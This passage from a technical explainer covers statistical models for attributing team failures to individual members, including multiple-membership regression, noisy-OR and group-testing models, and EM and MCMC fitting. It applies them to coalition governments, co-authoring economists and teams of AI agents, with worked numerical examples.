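The repair achieves nothing if the weakest member decides the outcome, but it helps if the outcome depends on the mean or the sum of the error rates. Team size affects these two measures differently. Adding a fourth agent with an error rate of 2% would lower the mean to 5% and raise the sum to 20%. A sum makes more sense for a pipeline, where each extra agent is another chance for failure. A mean may suit agents that pool their estimates.

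An analyst who tests the weakest-member rule with weights that add up to 1 should include a constant in the weight formula. Without one, the two unmarked agents in a team of three each keep an initial weight of 1/3 regardless of the coefficient, so the marked agent's final weight can't exceed 0.6. A strongly negative constant removes this limit.

In Rosche's model, a member contributes its weight multiplied by its total effect, which combines the effects of its known characteristics with its own random effect. The weights alone are therefore not shares of the blame. An agent with a weight of 0.27 may add a lot to the failure rate, even if a teammate with a weight of 0.46 adds nothing because its total effect is zero. The weights are also hard to estimate when members barely differ in their effects, since any weighting then gives nearly the same prediction. Rosche cautions that the model may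 have no unique solution without enough data and a well-chosen weight formula.

Rosche's model, like other random-effects models, assumes that the members' effects are unrelated to the other variables. This assumption fails if a developer sends the hardest tasks to the best agents, because the agents' skill then hides some of the effect of difficulty. Rosche notes that an analyst can correct the estimate for such a variable by also including its average for each member, in this case the average difficulty of each agent's tasks.

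### What happens when an analysis ignores shared members

Researchers who study coalitions usually avoid multiple-membership models. Some average the parties' characteristics and analyse one row per government. Others copy the government's outcome to every party in it and analyse one row per party. Companies do something similar to the second approach when they record a team's failure against every agent that took part and compare the agents' failure rates.

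Rosche tested both shortcuts with simulated outcomes. He kept the real pattern of which parties had governed together, which covered 312 parties, 628 governments and 29 countries. He then generated outcomes in which a party characteristic, a government characteristic and a country characteristic each had a true effect of 1. He varied how much the parties differed in other ways and simulated 1,000 datasets for each setting.

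The table shows the *coverage* of each method, which is how often its 95% intervals contained the true effect. A sound method should have coverage of about 95%.

| Method | Party effect | Government effect | Country effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging, ordinary standard errors | about 40% | about 60% | about 40% |
| Averaging, clustered standard errors | about 90% | about 90% | about 90% |
| Copying, ordinary standard errors | near 0% | 20–40% | 20–40% |
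| Copying, clustered standard errors | near 0% | about 90% | about 90% |

Averaging gave estimates that were right on average, but it greatly understated their uncertainty. The estimates also varied more than twice as much from dataset to dataset as those of the multiple-membership model, which recovered the true effects accurately. Clustered standard errors, which allow for any similarity among governments in the same country, corrected most of the understated uncertainty, but correcting all of it required about 200 countries.

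Copying did more damage because it also biased the estimates. The outcome in the simulation depended on the average of the parties' characteristics, so each party in a coalition of three contributed only a third of that average. If its partners' characteristics are unrelated to its own, comparing parties one at a time will find only about a third of the effect. Clustering can't correct this bias because it changes only the margin of error.

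This problem may be worse for a developer who tests AI agents. Ordinary standard errors understated the uncertainty in party effects by more when parties took part in more governments, and an agent can easily take part in hundreds of runs. Clustering by country worked fairly well because Rosche had 29 separate countries. If a developer draws every team from a single pool of ten agents, shared members connect all the runs, so there are no separate clusters to use.

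Rosche generated these outcomes from the same kind of model that he recommended, which favours that model. The results are good evidence that ignoring shared members leads to substantial errors when members have lasting effects, but they can't show that those effects combine as a weighted sum in real teams.

He also tested the model with inaccurate weights. In this test, the true party effect was 10 and the true weights were unequal. The model recovered the effect of 10 when it had the right weights, while a plain average gave 9.1. As the estimated weights became less accurate and moved toward equality, the model's estimate fell toward 9.1. Estimating the weights therefore did no worse than assuming equal ones, although Rosche notes that this may not hold if the analysis omits an important variable. The gain from estimating them was modest, so a developer with little data could reasonably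 start with equal weights.

### How much the parties mattered

Rosche then applied the model to the survival of the same 628 governments, which held office between 1944 and 2014. Differences between parties accounted for 14% of the variance in survival and differences between countries for 12%. Rosche concludes that survival depends more on the parties than on the country's institutions, though the two figures are close. Nearly three quarters of the variance was specific to individual governments. Who took part explains only a modest share of the variation in outcomes, as in Bonhomme's study of economists.

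Rosche also examined whether governments fall sooner when their parties depend on members for funding. He reasoned that leaders who rely on their members have less freedom to compromise with coalition partners. An analysis that averaged the parties and ignored shared membership estimated the effect at −0.25, with a 95% interval from −0.39 to −0.11. The multiple-membership model gave −0.37, with an interval from −0.62 to −0.13. The effect stayed at −0.37 when he estimated the weights, which means governments lasted about 154 days less for each additional 10 percentage points of funding from members.

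The wider interval is the more important change, because the simulations showed that ignoring shared members makes intervals too narrow. The change in the estimate from −0.25 to −0.37 is harder to interpret. Averaging gave unbiased estimates of party effects in the simulations, and −0.25 lies well inside the wider interval, so the difference could be due to chance.

Less cohesive parties had larger estimated weights in this effect, but the interval for β ran from −1.92 to −0.12. Even with 628 governments, cohesion could affect a party's weight a great deal or hardly at all.

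### Explaining a group by its members' scores

Sometimes an analyst has a score for each member and wants to know whether groups with higher scores do better. Croon and van Veldhoven (2007), in *Predicting group-level outcome variables from variables measured at the individual level*, proposed a model for this. McDonald and colleagues write it as two equations:

Y = α + βξ + γZ + ε

X = ξ + ν

Y is the group's outcome, Z is a known characteristic of the group, and ξ is a quality of the group that nobody observes directly. X is one member's score, which equals ξ plus that member's deviation, ν.

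Suppose a company has a large pool of agents in each department, all working from that department's instructions. The company tests four agents from each department for carefulness and wants to know whether departments with more careful agents have fewer failed projects. Here, ξ is how careful the department's agents are in general, and the four test scores are noisy measurements of it.

The obvious approach is to average the four scores and use the average in an ordinary regression. But an average of four scores is partly luck. Becker, Breustedt and Zuber (2018), in *Surpassing Simple Aggregation*, give a formula for its reliability:

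reliability = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

where τ² is the variance between groups, σ² is the variance among members of the same group, and n is the number of members measured. If τ² is 1, σ² is 4 and the company tests four agents, the reliability is 1/(1 + 4/4), or 0.5.

In a regression with no other variables, a reliability of 0.5 halves the estimated effect. Suppose each extra point of carefulness actually lowers a department's failure rate by 10 percentage points. Departments that average 8 and 4 on the test differ by four points, but half of this difference is typically luck, so their true carefulness differs by about two points and their failure rates by about 20 percentage points. The regression divides 20 by four and gives an effect of 5 percentage points. Adding more departments would make the company more confident in this estimate without correcting it. Testing 36 agents in each department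 would raise the reliability to 0.9 and the estimated effect to 9 percentage points.

The correction shrinks each group's average toward the overall average before the regression. If the average over all departments is 6 and the reliability is 0.5, the department score of 8 becomes 7 and the score of 4 becomes 5. The adjusted scores differ by two points, and dividing 20 by two gives the true effect of 10.

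The choice of method can change a study's conclusion. Becker and colleagues used survey data from 98 countries to study whether democracies last longer when their citizens support democratic values. They found no significant effect when they used plain averages of the survey answers, but they did find one when they used either of two methods that separate differences between countries from differences within them.

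Croon and van Veldhoven's model suits the company with a large pool of similar agents better than a typical AI team. It treats the members as interchangeable measures of one shared quality, but a planner, a coder and a verifier are not interchangeable. If the developer has tested all three thoroughly, their average score covers the whole team and has no sampling error to correct. Short tests would still leave measurement error in each agent's score, but longer tests can reduce it.

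### Whether the correction is worth using

In *Predicting Group-Level Outcome Variables*, Foster-Johnson and Kromrey (2018) compared the correction with plain averages in simulated data and found little reason to prefer the correction. Their earlier conference paper, *Group-Level Outcomes in Multilevel Designs*, describes the simulation's design. They drew 10,000 samples for each of 23,328 combinations of conditions, with 25 to 100 groups and three to seven individual characteristics.

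Both methods kept false positives at or below the intended 5%. They worked best with White's adjustment, which allows the noise to be larger in some groups than in others. With the adjustment, plain averages detected a real effect about 65% of the time on average, and the correction about 35%. The correction was slightly better than plain averages at detecting effects of individual characteristics, its intended use, but notably worse at detecting effects of group characteristics.

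The correction was also unstable. It failed to produce a solution in 7% of samples. When the individual and group characteristics were strongly correlated, the standard deviation of its bias across conditions was 2.07, compared with about 0.11 for plain averages, even though no true coefficient exceeded 0.32. Kromrey and Foster-Johnson suspect that the adjustment makes some variables nearly identical, so the regression can't separate their effects.

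These results don't refute the argument about reliability. Halving a coefficient of 0.20 produces an error of only 0.10, which is small compared with some of the errors the correction introduced. Unreliable averages still matter to a developer who cares about the size of an effect, but testing more agents per group is safer than correcting unreliable averages from a few dozen groups.

Later researchers have tried to make the approach more stable or more general. *MultiLevelOptimalBayes-Intro* describes a method by Dashuk and colleagues (2025) that accepts some bias to get less variable estimates in small samples. Bennink replaces the continuous group quality with a few hidden types of group, which suits scores such as pass or fail. McDonald and colleagues use the whole distribution of scores within each group instead of its average, so their method can distinguish a group of mediocre members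 from one with excellent and terrible members. It works best with far more members than most AI teams have.

Croon and van Veldhoven's model explains differences between groups and does not rank their members. Suppose three agents score 2, 8 and 8 for carefulness, and their team fails. The model uses the scores only to estimate the team's carefulness, so its prediction would be the same if the first two agents swapped scores. If it shows that careful teams fail less often, the developer might replace the agent that scored 2. But the model has no term for that agent's effect on the team's results, and the agent may have had nothing to do with the failure.

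## Latent-variable models of success and failure

If a developer records only that a run failed, the record doesn't show whether one agent or several made an error. Attributing the failure to individual agents therefore requires an assumption about how their unobserved errors combine to produce the team's result. The additive model sums the agents' contributions, which overestimates the team's failure rate when failure rates are high. A latent-variable model instead gives each agent an unobserved probability of making an error and specifies when errors cause the run to fail.

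### When one fatal error is enough

The simplest rule is that a run fails if at least one agent makes a fatal error. Suppose that each agent makes one with its own fixed probability, p, independently of the others. The team succeeds only if every member avoids a fatal error, so:

success rate = (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Computer scientists call this a *noisy-OR* model, because the run fails if the first agent errs, or the second, or any other. *Variational Probabilistic Inference and the QMR-DT Network* (Jaakkola and Jordan, 2011) describes a medical version that links about 600 diseases to about 4,000 findings, such as symptoms. Each disease present has some probability of producing a given finding by itself. In a model of a team, the agents correspond to the diseases and the failure to the finding.

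Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

−log(success rate) = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ, where w = −log(1 − p)

An agent that never errs has a w of zero, and w grows as the agent's error rate rises. The developer can keep the additive model's matrix of rosters and replace each team's failure rate with −log of its success rate. The data then determine an agent's error rate under largely the same conditions as in the additive model. *Noisy-OR Models with Latent Confounding* (Hyttinen, Eberhardt and Hoyer, 2012) describes a similar parallel between linear and noisy-OR models for networks of causes and effects.

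The model still can't separate the error rates of two agents that always work together, but it does limit them. If a pair fails in 30% of its runs, neither agent can have an error rate above 30%, because a fatal error by either one makes the run fail.

In the earlier example, the pairs A–B, A–C and B–C succeeded in 72%, 54% and 48% of runs. Let a, b and c now stand for each agent's chance of avoiding a fatal error:

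- a × b = 0.72
- a × c = 0.54
- b × c = 0.48

Multiplying the three pairs' success rates gives 0.1866. Each agent's own success rate appears twice in that product, so a × b × c is its square root, 0.432. Dividing 0.432 by 0.48, the success rate for B and C together, gives 0.9 for A. Dividing it by the other two pairs' rates gives 0.8 for B and 0.6 for C, so the error rates for A, B and C are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4.

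| | Additive model | Noisy-OR model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 11% | 10% |
| B | 17% | 20% |
| C | 35% | 40% |
| Predicted failure rate of A, B and C together | 63% | 56.8% |

### Testing the rule on the full team

Both models fit the three pairs perfectly, so more runs of the pairs wouldn't show which is right. Running all three agents together would, because the models' predictions for that team differ by about six percentage points. The developer would need about 400 runs of each of the four teams for that gap to be twice its standard error.

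Bonhomme's factor for team size complicates the test, since a factor of 0.9 for teams of three would let the additive model fit 56.8% too. But that factor is the same for every team of three, whereas in the noisy-OR model the overlap between errors depends on how often the members err. To match the noisy-OR model for three agents that each err in 5% of runs, the additive model would need a factor of about 0.98. Testing both a team whose members rarely err and one whose members often err would therefore distinguish the two models.

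Jaakkola and Jordan also include a *leak*, the probability that a finding has a cause outside the model. For agents, that cause could be a broken tool or a badly written task. The three pairs alone can't determine the leak. If it were 10%, error rates of about 5%, 16% and 37% would fit the pairs equally well, but the full team would fail in 54.5% of runs instead of 56.8%. Measuring this difference would take more than 2,000 runs of each team. A leak always lowers the predicted failure rate for the full team in this example, so it couldn't explain a rate of 63%.

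The assumption of independence matters more. *Odds Law* (2026) gives limits that hold without it, for a process in which every stage must be correct. The failure rate can't be lower than the highest individual error rate or higher than the sum of all the error rates. If agents A, B and C have error rates of 10%, 20% and 40%, the failure rate could be from 40%, if A and B err only when C does, to 70%, if no two agents err in the same run. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) warns that the assumption is often false because components share models, data or infrastructure.

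Agents can also recover from errors, so *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats the product formula only as a baseline. It cites figures for GPT-4 code edits, which eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall but only 57.2% after a failed edit. In a team, recovery may depend on another agent. If a verifier catches half of C's errors, C makes fewer fatal errors with that verifier than without it, so no single rate of fatal errors describes C.

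Some evidence suggests that the effects of weak agents multiply. In *Is a team only as strong as its weakest link?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a software team of five agents with different roles and replaced members with a weaker language model. They measured the effect of each weak member separately, then added weak members one after another. With several weak members, the team completed a smaller share of the required features than with any one of them alone, and the share stayed close to what multiplying the separate effects would predict. If one weak member cuts completion to 80% of the original level and another cuts it to 70%, the product rule predicts 56% for both together, while a weakest-link rule predicts 70%.

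This is a small test, with ten repeats per team and fairly old models. A weak engineer was also enough to make the project fail, so any team with one has a predicted completion rate near zero, whatever its other members do. The product rule could therefore have been wrong for only a few teams.

### Which agent erred in a particular run

The noisy-OR model also gives the chance that each agent erred in a failed run. A makes a fatal error in 10% of runs with B and C, and every run with a fatal error fails. Since 56.8% of runs fail, A erred in 0.1/0.568 of the failures, or about 18%. The same calculation gives 35% for B and 70% for C.

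These chances add up to 1.23, which is the average number of agents that made a fatal error in a failed run. The sum exceeds 1 because more than one agent can err in the same run. Exactly one agent erred in 78% of the failures, two did in 20% and all three did in about 1%. Dividing each chance by 1.23 would give shares that add up to 1, but they would no longer be the chances that the agents erred.

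In the 22% of failures where two or more agents made fatal errors, correcting only one agent would not have saved the run. C erred in 70% of all failures but was the only agent to err in about 50%.

Evidence about one agent changes the probability that the others erred. Suppose someone checks the trace of a failed run and finds that C made no fatal error. A or B must then be at fault, so the chance that A erred doubles from 18% to 36%, and B's rises from 35% to 71%. If C did make a fatal error, that explains the failure, and the chances for A and B fall back to their usual 10% and 20%.

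These figures describe this team's failures in general. If a task is unusually hard for A, the chance that A caused the failure may be much higher than 18%, but the model can't account for this without information about the task.

### When every agent has to err

Developers sometimes give several agents the same job so that one can succeed where another fails. If any correct answer is enough, for example because a program can check the answers, the run fails only if all the agents err:

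failure rate = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Now the logarithm of the failure rate, rather than the success rate, is a sum over members. With error rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, the team fails in 0.8% of runs. A majority vote falls between the two rules because the run fails if at least two of the three agents err. The table assumes that the agents err independently and, for the vote, that two wrong agents always outvote the correct one.

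| The run fails if | Failure rate | A erred, if the run failed | B erred | C erred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one agent errs | 56.8% | 18% | 35% | 70% |
| At least two agents err | 12.4% | 42% | 74% | 90% |
| All three agents err | 0.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The agents have the same error rates in every row, but who is to blame for a failure depends on the rule. A probably made no error if one error is enough to cause a failure, but certainly made one if all three agents must err. In the last row, correcting any one agent's error would have prevented the failure, so it can't be attributed to one agent alone.

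The rule also changes which repair is worth making. If one error is enough, halving C's error rate lowers the team's failure rate from 56.8% to 42.4%, while halving A's lowers it only to 54.4%. If all three must err, halving any agent's error rate halves the team's failure rate, so the developer should choose whichever repair is cheapest.

Choosing the wrong rule can badly distort the estimates. If the developer assumed that both members of a pair must err for the pair to fail, the same data on pairs would give error rates of about 50% for A, 56% for B and 92% for C. The model would then predict a failure rate of 26% for the full team, less than half the rate that either of the other models predicts. If one error is in fact enough to make the team fail, a few dozen runs of the full team would be enough to reject this model. It's usually better to work out the rule from how the system is built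 and then check it against the data.

Voting doesn't always beat using the best agent. The vote among A, B and C fails in 12.4% of runs, but A alone would fail in only 10%. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, found a similar pattern when three models read web pages and listed the official hazard codes for chemicals. For substances with more than one code, GPT-5-mini failed in none of 70 runs, Gemini-2.5-Flash in 7 of 69 and Qwen2.5-VL-3B in 30 of 70. A majority vote failed in 1 of 70. The vote was clearly better than the weakest model, but with only seven substances and ten attempts at each, the data are too few to rank it against the strongest.

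The part of the system that combines the answers can fail as well. Tunctürk and colleagues give this formula:

failure rate = v + (1 − v) × m

Here v is the chance that the voter fails and m is the chance that most of the agents err. However good the agents are, the failure rate can't fall below v. A voter that failed 5% of the time would have erased most of the vote's advantage over Gemini-2.5-Flash. Copying the last agent in a chain also can't correct an earlier agent's mistake, because every copy receives the same bad input. The developer may therefore need a different rule for each part of the system, such as a vote among three readers inside a chain where any other error makes the whole system fail.

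### Finding a few faulty agents

*Group testing* is a special case of the rule that one error is enough to make the group fail. It assumes that a few agents are faulty and always cause failure, while the rest never do. Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett (2019), in *Group Testing*, trace the method to Robert Dorfman, who proposed it in 1943 to find syphilis among American soldiers. He suggested mixing blood from many soldiers and testing the mixture. A negative result would clear everyone in the group, and a positive result would mean that at least one soldier was infected.

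A developer can choose rosters in the same way. Suppose that exactly one of eight agents is faulty and that any four of them can do the task together. Three runs are enough to find it:

1. Agents 5, 6, 7 and 8
2. Agents 3, 4, 7 and 8
3. Agents 2, 4, 6 and 8

Each agent takes part in a different combination of runs. For example, if the first two runs fail and the third succeeds, agent 7 must be the faulty one. Testing the agents one at a time could take seven runs.

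The number of runs needed depends heavily on how many agents are faulty. T runs can produce at most 2ᵀ patterns of success and failure, and each possible set of faulty agents needs its own pattern. If two of 100 agents are faulty, there are 4,950 possible pairs, so the developer needs at least 13 runs. If 50 are faulty, the minimum rises to 97, which is barely fewer than the 100 runs needed to test each agent alone.

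These are minimums, and they are hard to reach with small teams. A run gives the most information when it is about as likely to fail as to succeed. With two faulty agents among 100, teams of about 30 meet this condition. A team of five would include a faulty agent only about 10% of the time, so most runs would succeed, and each success would clear only five agents.

Failures are harder to use than successes because a failure shows only that at least one member is faulty. Jaakkola and Jordan faced the same difficulty in medical diagnosis. A computer can process each absent symptom quickly, but the work can grow exponentially with the number of symptoms present (positive findings). They estimated that exact calculation would take an average of 50 years per case on computers of the time for a set of difficult cases with a median of 36 positive findings.

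Real agents seldom fail every time. Aldridge and colleagues describe a version of group testing with *dilution noise*, in which a faulty item affects the test only some of the time. This is the noisy-OR model with one error rate for all faulty agents and a rate of zero for the others. A success no longer proves that every agent on the team is sound. If faulty agents err in 40% of runs, the developer needs six successes before the chance that a faulty agent made no errors in those runs falls to about 5%. Another version, *threshold group testing*, gives a positive result only when the faulty share of the group is large enough, which resembles a majority vote.

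*Who is Introducing the Failure?* (2025) uses a similar matrix for AI agents, with a row for each run and a 1 for each agent that appears in that run. Its rows record which agents happened to appear in repeated runs, whereas in group testing the experimenter chooses the rosters in advance.

### When an agent's value depends on its teammates

*Complementarity* means that an agent's contribution depends on its teammates. It can arise even when every agent has a fixed error rate. Suppose a developer has two careful agents, which err in 10% of runs, and two careless ones, which err in 40%, and wants to form two pairs. If one error is enough to cause failure, pairing the careful agents with each other and the careless agents with each other gives an average success rate of 58.5%, against 54% for mixed pairs. If failure requires both agents to err, mixed pairs are better, with a failure rate of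 4% instead of 8.5%.

Developers can use such differences to choose teams. The framework in *Which Models Work Well Together?* (2026) scores language models on their individual ability, how rarely they fail together, and how much their predictions differ. Teams chosen this way did consistently better on several benchmarks than teams chosen for ability alone.

Bonhomme's nonlinear model estimates complementarity without assuming a rule for how workers' contributions combine. It sorts workers into a few hidden types and gives each combination of types its own distribution of results, so four types working in pairs have ten distributions. A type that does poorly alone can do well with a particular partner, which neither the additive model nor the noisy-OR model allows.

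We can infer these types from the data because each agent produces several results. Suppose that half of a company's agents succeed in 90% of runs and half in 50%. If each agent runs once, alone, 70% of the runs succeed, as they would if every agent had a 70% success rate. If each runs twice, 53% of agents succeed both times, compared with 49% if the agents were identical. But a company where 80% of agents succeed in 80% of runs, and the rest in 30%, would also produce 70% and 53%. A third run distinguishes the two companies, since 42.7% of agents succeed all three times in the first and 41.5% in the second.

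Bonhomme's argument follows the same logic. Three solo results per worker determine how common each type of worker is and how well it performs alone. Results from pairs of workers who have each produced once alone and once together then show how each combination of types performs. He notes that pairs who collaborate at least three times can provide similar evidence about people who never work alone.

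Pass/fail results carry less information than his measure of journal quality. A model with four types has seven unknowns: four success rates and three population shares (the fourth share follows from the others). Each extra solo run per agent adds only one equation, so the developer would need at least seven runs per agent. The small gap between 42.7% and 41.5% suggests that the developer would also need many agents.

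### What Bonhomme found about pairs

Bonhomme fitted the model to 31,782 articles by 4,825 economists, using only articles with one or two authors. He used an approximate method because an exact calculation would have to cover every possible assignment of types to authors. The table gives the estimated average journal quality for four types, which make up 15%, 20%, 36% and 29% of the authors.

| | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 | Type 4 |
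|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.59 | 0.80 | 2.56 | 14.94 |
| With type 1 | 0.59 | 0.84 | 2.44 | 11.27 |
| With type 2 | 0.84 | 0.59 | 1.61 | 4.07 |
| With type 3 | 2.44 | 1.61 | 3.81 | 10.12 |
| With type 4 | 11.27 | 4.07 | 10.12 | 23.34 |

Suppose that two authors of type 4, the top type, and two of type 3 write one article per pair. If each works with their own type, the two articles have a total quality of 27.15 on average (23.34 for the type-4 pair and 3.81 for the type-3 pair). In mixed pairs, the total is 20.24 (10.12 each). An additive model would predict the same total for both arrangements.

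Whether this counts as complementarity depends partly on the scale. Replacing a type-3 partner with a type-4 partner adds 13.2 points for a type-4 author and 6.3 points for a type-3 author. But the type-3 author gains slightly more in proportion, with output rising by a factor of 2.7 compared with 2.3 for the type-4 author. Points are the right scale for maximizing the total. For the same reason, a developer who wants as many successful runs as possible should look for complementarity in success rates, even if the agents' effects on the logarithm of the success rate are exactly additive.

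The table also suggests that type 1 is a much better partner than type 2 for a top author, despite doing slightly worse alone. This result is uncertain because when Bonhomme modelled how teams form as well as what they produce, he found almost no collaborations between the highest and lowest types, which left little evidence about how well they work. The advantage of pairing two top authors appeared in all the versions he reported, but the other patterns varied.

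He found similar results for inventors, measuring output by how often later patents cited theirs. The top type averaged 65 citations alone and 113 in a pair. The higher returns to pairing top inventors also appeared in patents from 2000 to 2005, which he had not used to fit the model. Interactions between inventors explained 5–8% of the variance in the main version of the model, but less than 1% when he also modelled team formation.

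### Why a small share of variance can matter

With four types, interactions between economists explained only about 2.4% of the variance in the quality of two-author articles. Differences between authors explained 29%, sorting explained 10%, and other factors explained most of the rest.

This share makes the interactions' effect on an article look smaller than it is, because variance is measured in squared units. The interactions have a variance of 3.92, so their typical size is the square root, or about 2 points of journal quality, compared with an average score of 7.45 for two-author articles in the sample.

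The share is also an average over all pairs in the data, so it can hide a large effect in a few of them. Suppose an AI company's teams normally fail in 30% of runs, but one pair of agents uses incompatible file formats and fails in 60%. If that pair accounts for 5% of all runs, the interaction explains at most about 2% of the variance in success and failure. A developer who looked only at this figure might decide to ignore interactions, even though separating the two agents would halve the failure rate of their runs. About 40 runs of the pair would be enough to reveal the problem if the developer already had good estimates of how each agent performs with others.

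## Fitting the models and checking the fit

A developer can solve for three unknown rates by hand when there are only three pairs. With fifty agents and hundreds of rosters, no set of rates will match every team's record exactly, so the developer has to find the set that fits best overall. Developers usually choose the set with the highest *likelihood*, which is the probability that the model with those rates would produce the observed outcomes.

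An additive model can be fitted with one regression. *COSAC* (2026) uses a ridge regression on existing runs to estimate every contribution within a team of language-model agents. The regression matrix has a column for each action available to each agent, so three agents with two possible actions each need six columns. Computation grows with the cube of the number of columns, but is still modest for a small team.

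Fitting becomes much harder when each agent has a hidden type or random effect and the outcomes don't follow a bell curve. Suppose each of 20 agents belongs to one of four hidden types. If every agent works alone, the developer can calculate the likelihood one agent at a time, adding four terms for each, or 80 in total. Once agent A works with agent B, the probability of their joint result depends on both of their types. If B also works with C, and C with D, the developer can no longer treat each agent separately. In general, the calculation has to cover every combination of types, and 20 agents have about 1.1 trillion of them. For the 4,825 economists in Bonhomme's nonlinear model, the number of combinations has more than 2,900 digits.

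Rotating agents among groups gives the runs shared members, which let a developer separate one agent's contribution from another's. But they also mean that all the runs have to be fitted together in one large calculation.

### Expectation-maximisation

This problem is easier for the noisy-OR model with fixed error rates, because the only hidden facts are which agents erred in each failed run. If the developer knew which agents had erred, they could estimate each agent's error rate by counting. If they knew the rates, they could calculate how likely each agent was to have erred in each failure. *Expectation-maximisation* (EM) starts from a guess and alternates between these two calculations.

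If we return to the pairs of A, B and C, with 100 runs per pair, and guess an error rate of 0.3 for every agent, each pair should fail in 51% of its runs (1 − 0.7 × 0.7).

The *expectation step* estimates the hidden errors. In a failed run, the chance that a given member erred is 0.3/0.51, or about 0.588. This is more than half because both members may have erred. A took part in 74 failed runs, so its expected number of errors is 74 × 0.588, or 43.5. The figures for B and C are 47.1 and 57.6. Successful runs add no errors to these totals, since a fatal error would have made them fail.

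The *maximisation step* treats these expected errors as observed counts. Each agent took part in 200 runs, so the new rates are 0.218 for A, 0.235 for B and 0.288 for C.

The next round starts from the new rates. When A and C fail together, C is now more likely than A to have erred (0.65 against 0.49), so C receives more of the expected errors.

| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
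| 1 | 0.218 | 0.235 | 0.288 |
| 2 | 0.189 | 0.216 | 0.314 |
| 5 | 0.147 | 0.191 | 0.372 |
| 10 | 0.123 | 0.185 | 0.395 |
| 50 | 0.101 | 0.199 | 0.400 |

No round can lower the likelihood, and each round takes little computation because the expectation step handles every failed run separately. But EM can take many rounds to converge. In round 11 no estimate moves by more than 0.002, yet a developer who stopped there would overstate A's error rate by 0.02, or about a fifth. EM also doesn't produce standard errors, so the developer has to get them another way, such as by resampling the runs and refitting many times.

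The likelihood of this model has a single peak, so any starting values above 0 and below 1 lead to the same answer if the data identify the rates. If two agents always work together, how EM divides the failures between them depends on the starting values. For example, if such a pair fails in 30% of its runs, starting both agents at 0.3 gives each a final rate of 0.16. Starting them at 0.4 and 0.1 gives 0.25 and 0.06, which fit the data equally well. Running EM from several starting points is a quick way to detect this problem.

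### Variational EM

For a model with hidden types, the expectation step itself requires the enormous sum over combinations of types. Bonhomme avoids this sum with a *mean-field* approximation, which treats the authors' types as independent given the data. Each author then needs only four probabilities, one for each type, which reduces the total number of probabilities to 19,300.

His algorithm alternates as EM does. It updates each author's probabilities while holding the others fixed, then re-estimates how common each type is and what each combination of types produces. At every stage it tries to raise this quantity:

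lower bound = log(likelihood) − gap

The gap measures how far the simplified probabilities are from the correct ones. It can't be negative, so the bound never exceeds the log of the likelihood. But if the gap is large, the values that maximize the bound may be far from those that maximize the likelihood.

Attribution involves exactly the kind of uncertainty that the mean-field approximation leaves out. Suppose half of a company's agents never err, and the other half are faulty and always make a run fail. Two agents work together once, and the run fails. At least one of them must be faulty, and the correct probability is two thirds for each. Separate probabilities can't express that at least one is faulty without specifying which. The best mean-field answer gives one agent a probability of one of being faulty and the other a probability of one half. Which agent is assigned probability one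 depends on the starting values and on which agent the algorithm updates first.

Real data are rarely this extreme, and more runs with other partners would soon separate the two agents. Bonhomme tested how much data his method needs by simulating output for real sets of collaborations. With four types, the true average for a pair of top authors was 2.35 on a logarithmic scale. With 156 authors and 896 articles, 95% of the estimates fell between −0.47 and 4.19, too wide a range to be useful. With 921 authors and 5,447 articles, the range narrowed to between 1.71 and 2.75.

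He also started the algorithm from different values, and the final estimates differed somewhat but led to similar conclusions about how much authors differ and who gains from working together. He had no established way to calculate the uncertainty of the estimates. Large teams are also hard to handle because the algorithm has to evaluate every combination of types within each team, which means 16 combinations for a pair and 1,024 for a team of five.

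Mean-field methods can also make estimates look too precise in models with random effects. In the additive model of A, B and C, the data determine the sum of two agents' contributions more precisely than the difference between them. Treating the contributions as independent ignores this, and would lower the standard error of the difference between A and B from 0.071 to about 0.047. Extra runs of the same pairs would shrink both figures, but the mean-field figure would still be too small.

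Goplerud, Papaspiliopoulos and Zanella (2023), in *Partially factorized variational inference for high-dimensional mixed models*, prove that this understatement of uncertainty can get worse as a dataset grows. In their models, each observation has one member from each of several categories, like a team with one planner and one coder. They also prove that, for normal distributions, an approximation that badly understates uncertainty converges slowly, so slow convergence is a useful warning of the problem. Their remedy keeps some of the dependence between the effects, and the computation it needs still grows only in proportion to the size of the data. The R package vglmer implements it.

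### Markov chain Monte Carlo

*Markov chain Monte Carlo* (MCMC) replaces the sum over hidden values with a sample. It starts with a value for every unknown, then repeatedly redraws one or a few at random, given the data and the current values of the rest. In the long run, it visits each combination of values in proportion to its *posterior* probability, which is its probability given the data and the analyst's prior assumptions. If agent C has the highest error rate in 97% of the draws, the probability that C is the worst agent is about 97%.

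Rosche used MCMC to fit his model of coalition governments because the model's likelihood has no known exact formula. He ran three chains of 10,000 iterations in JAGS, a general MCMC program, and discarded the first 5,000 iterations of each so that the starting values wouldn't affect the results. Running several chains makes it possible to compare them. They have probably converged if they start far apart and settle on the same range of values, but their average means little if they settle on different ranges.

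The analyst must also choose *priors*, distributions that describe which values are plausible before the analyst sees the data. Rosche chose wide ones, such as a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 for each coefficient, and found that other choices didn't change his results.

His R package, *bml*, makes the method fairly easy to use. The user names the columns that identify the members and the groups, sets the weights (1/n for a plain average) and specifies a random effect for each member. The outcome can be a continuous measure, success or failure, or the time until an event. For success or failure, the package adds the members' effects on a log-odds scale, so a developer who wants the noisy-OR rule would probably have to write the model directly in JAGS.

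MCMC takes much longer than EM or a regression, which matters when a developer wants to refit the model hundreds of times as a check. It is especially slow when two agents nearly always work together. When one agent's estimated contribution rises, the other's must fall, so a sampler that changes one value at a time can only move in tiny steps. The chains may look stable long before they have covered the range of plausible values.

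A Bayesian model can also carry uncertainty from one stage of an analysis to the next. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) predicts how well teams of language models do on scientific tasks from the models' behavior in games. Language models with few or highly variable game results get wider intervals, and the Bayesian model pulls extreme scores toward the average. It fits both stages together, so the results on scientific tasks also affect the game scores. This makes the estimates more consistent with each other, but a developer who wanted an independent test of an agent's character would have to fit the two stages separately.

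### Restricted maximum likelihood

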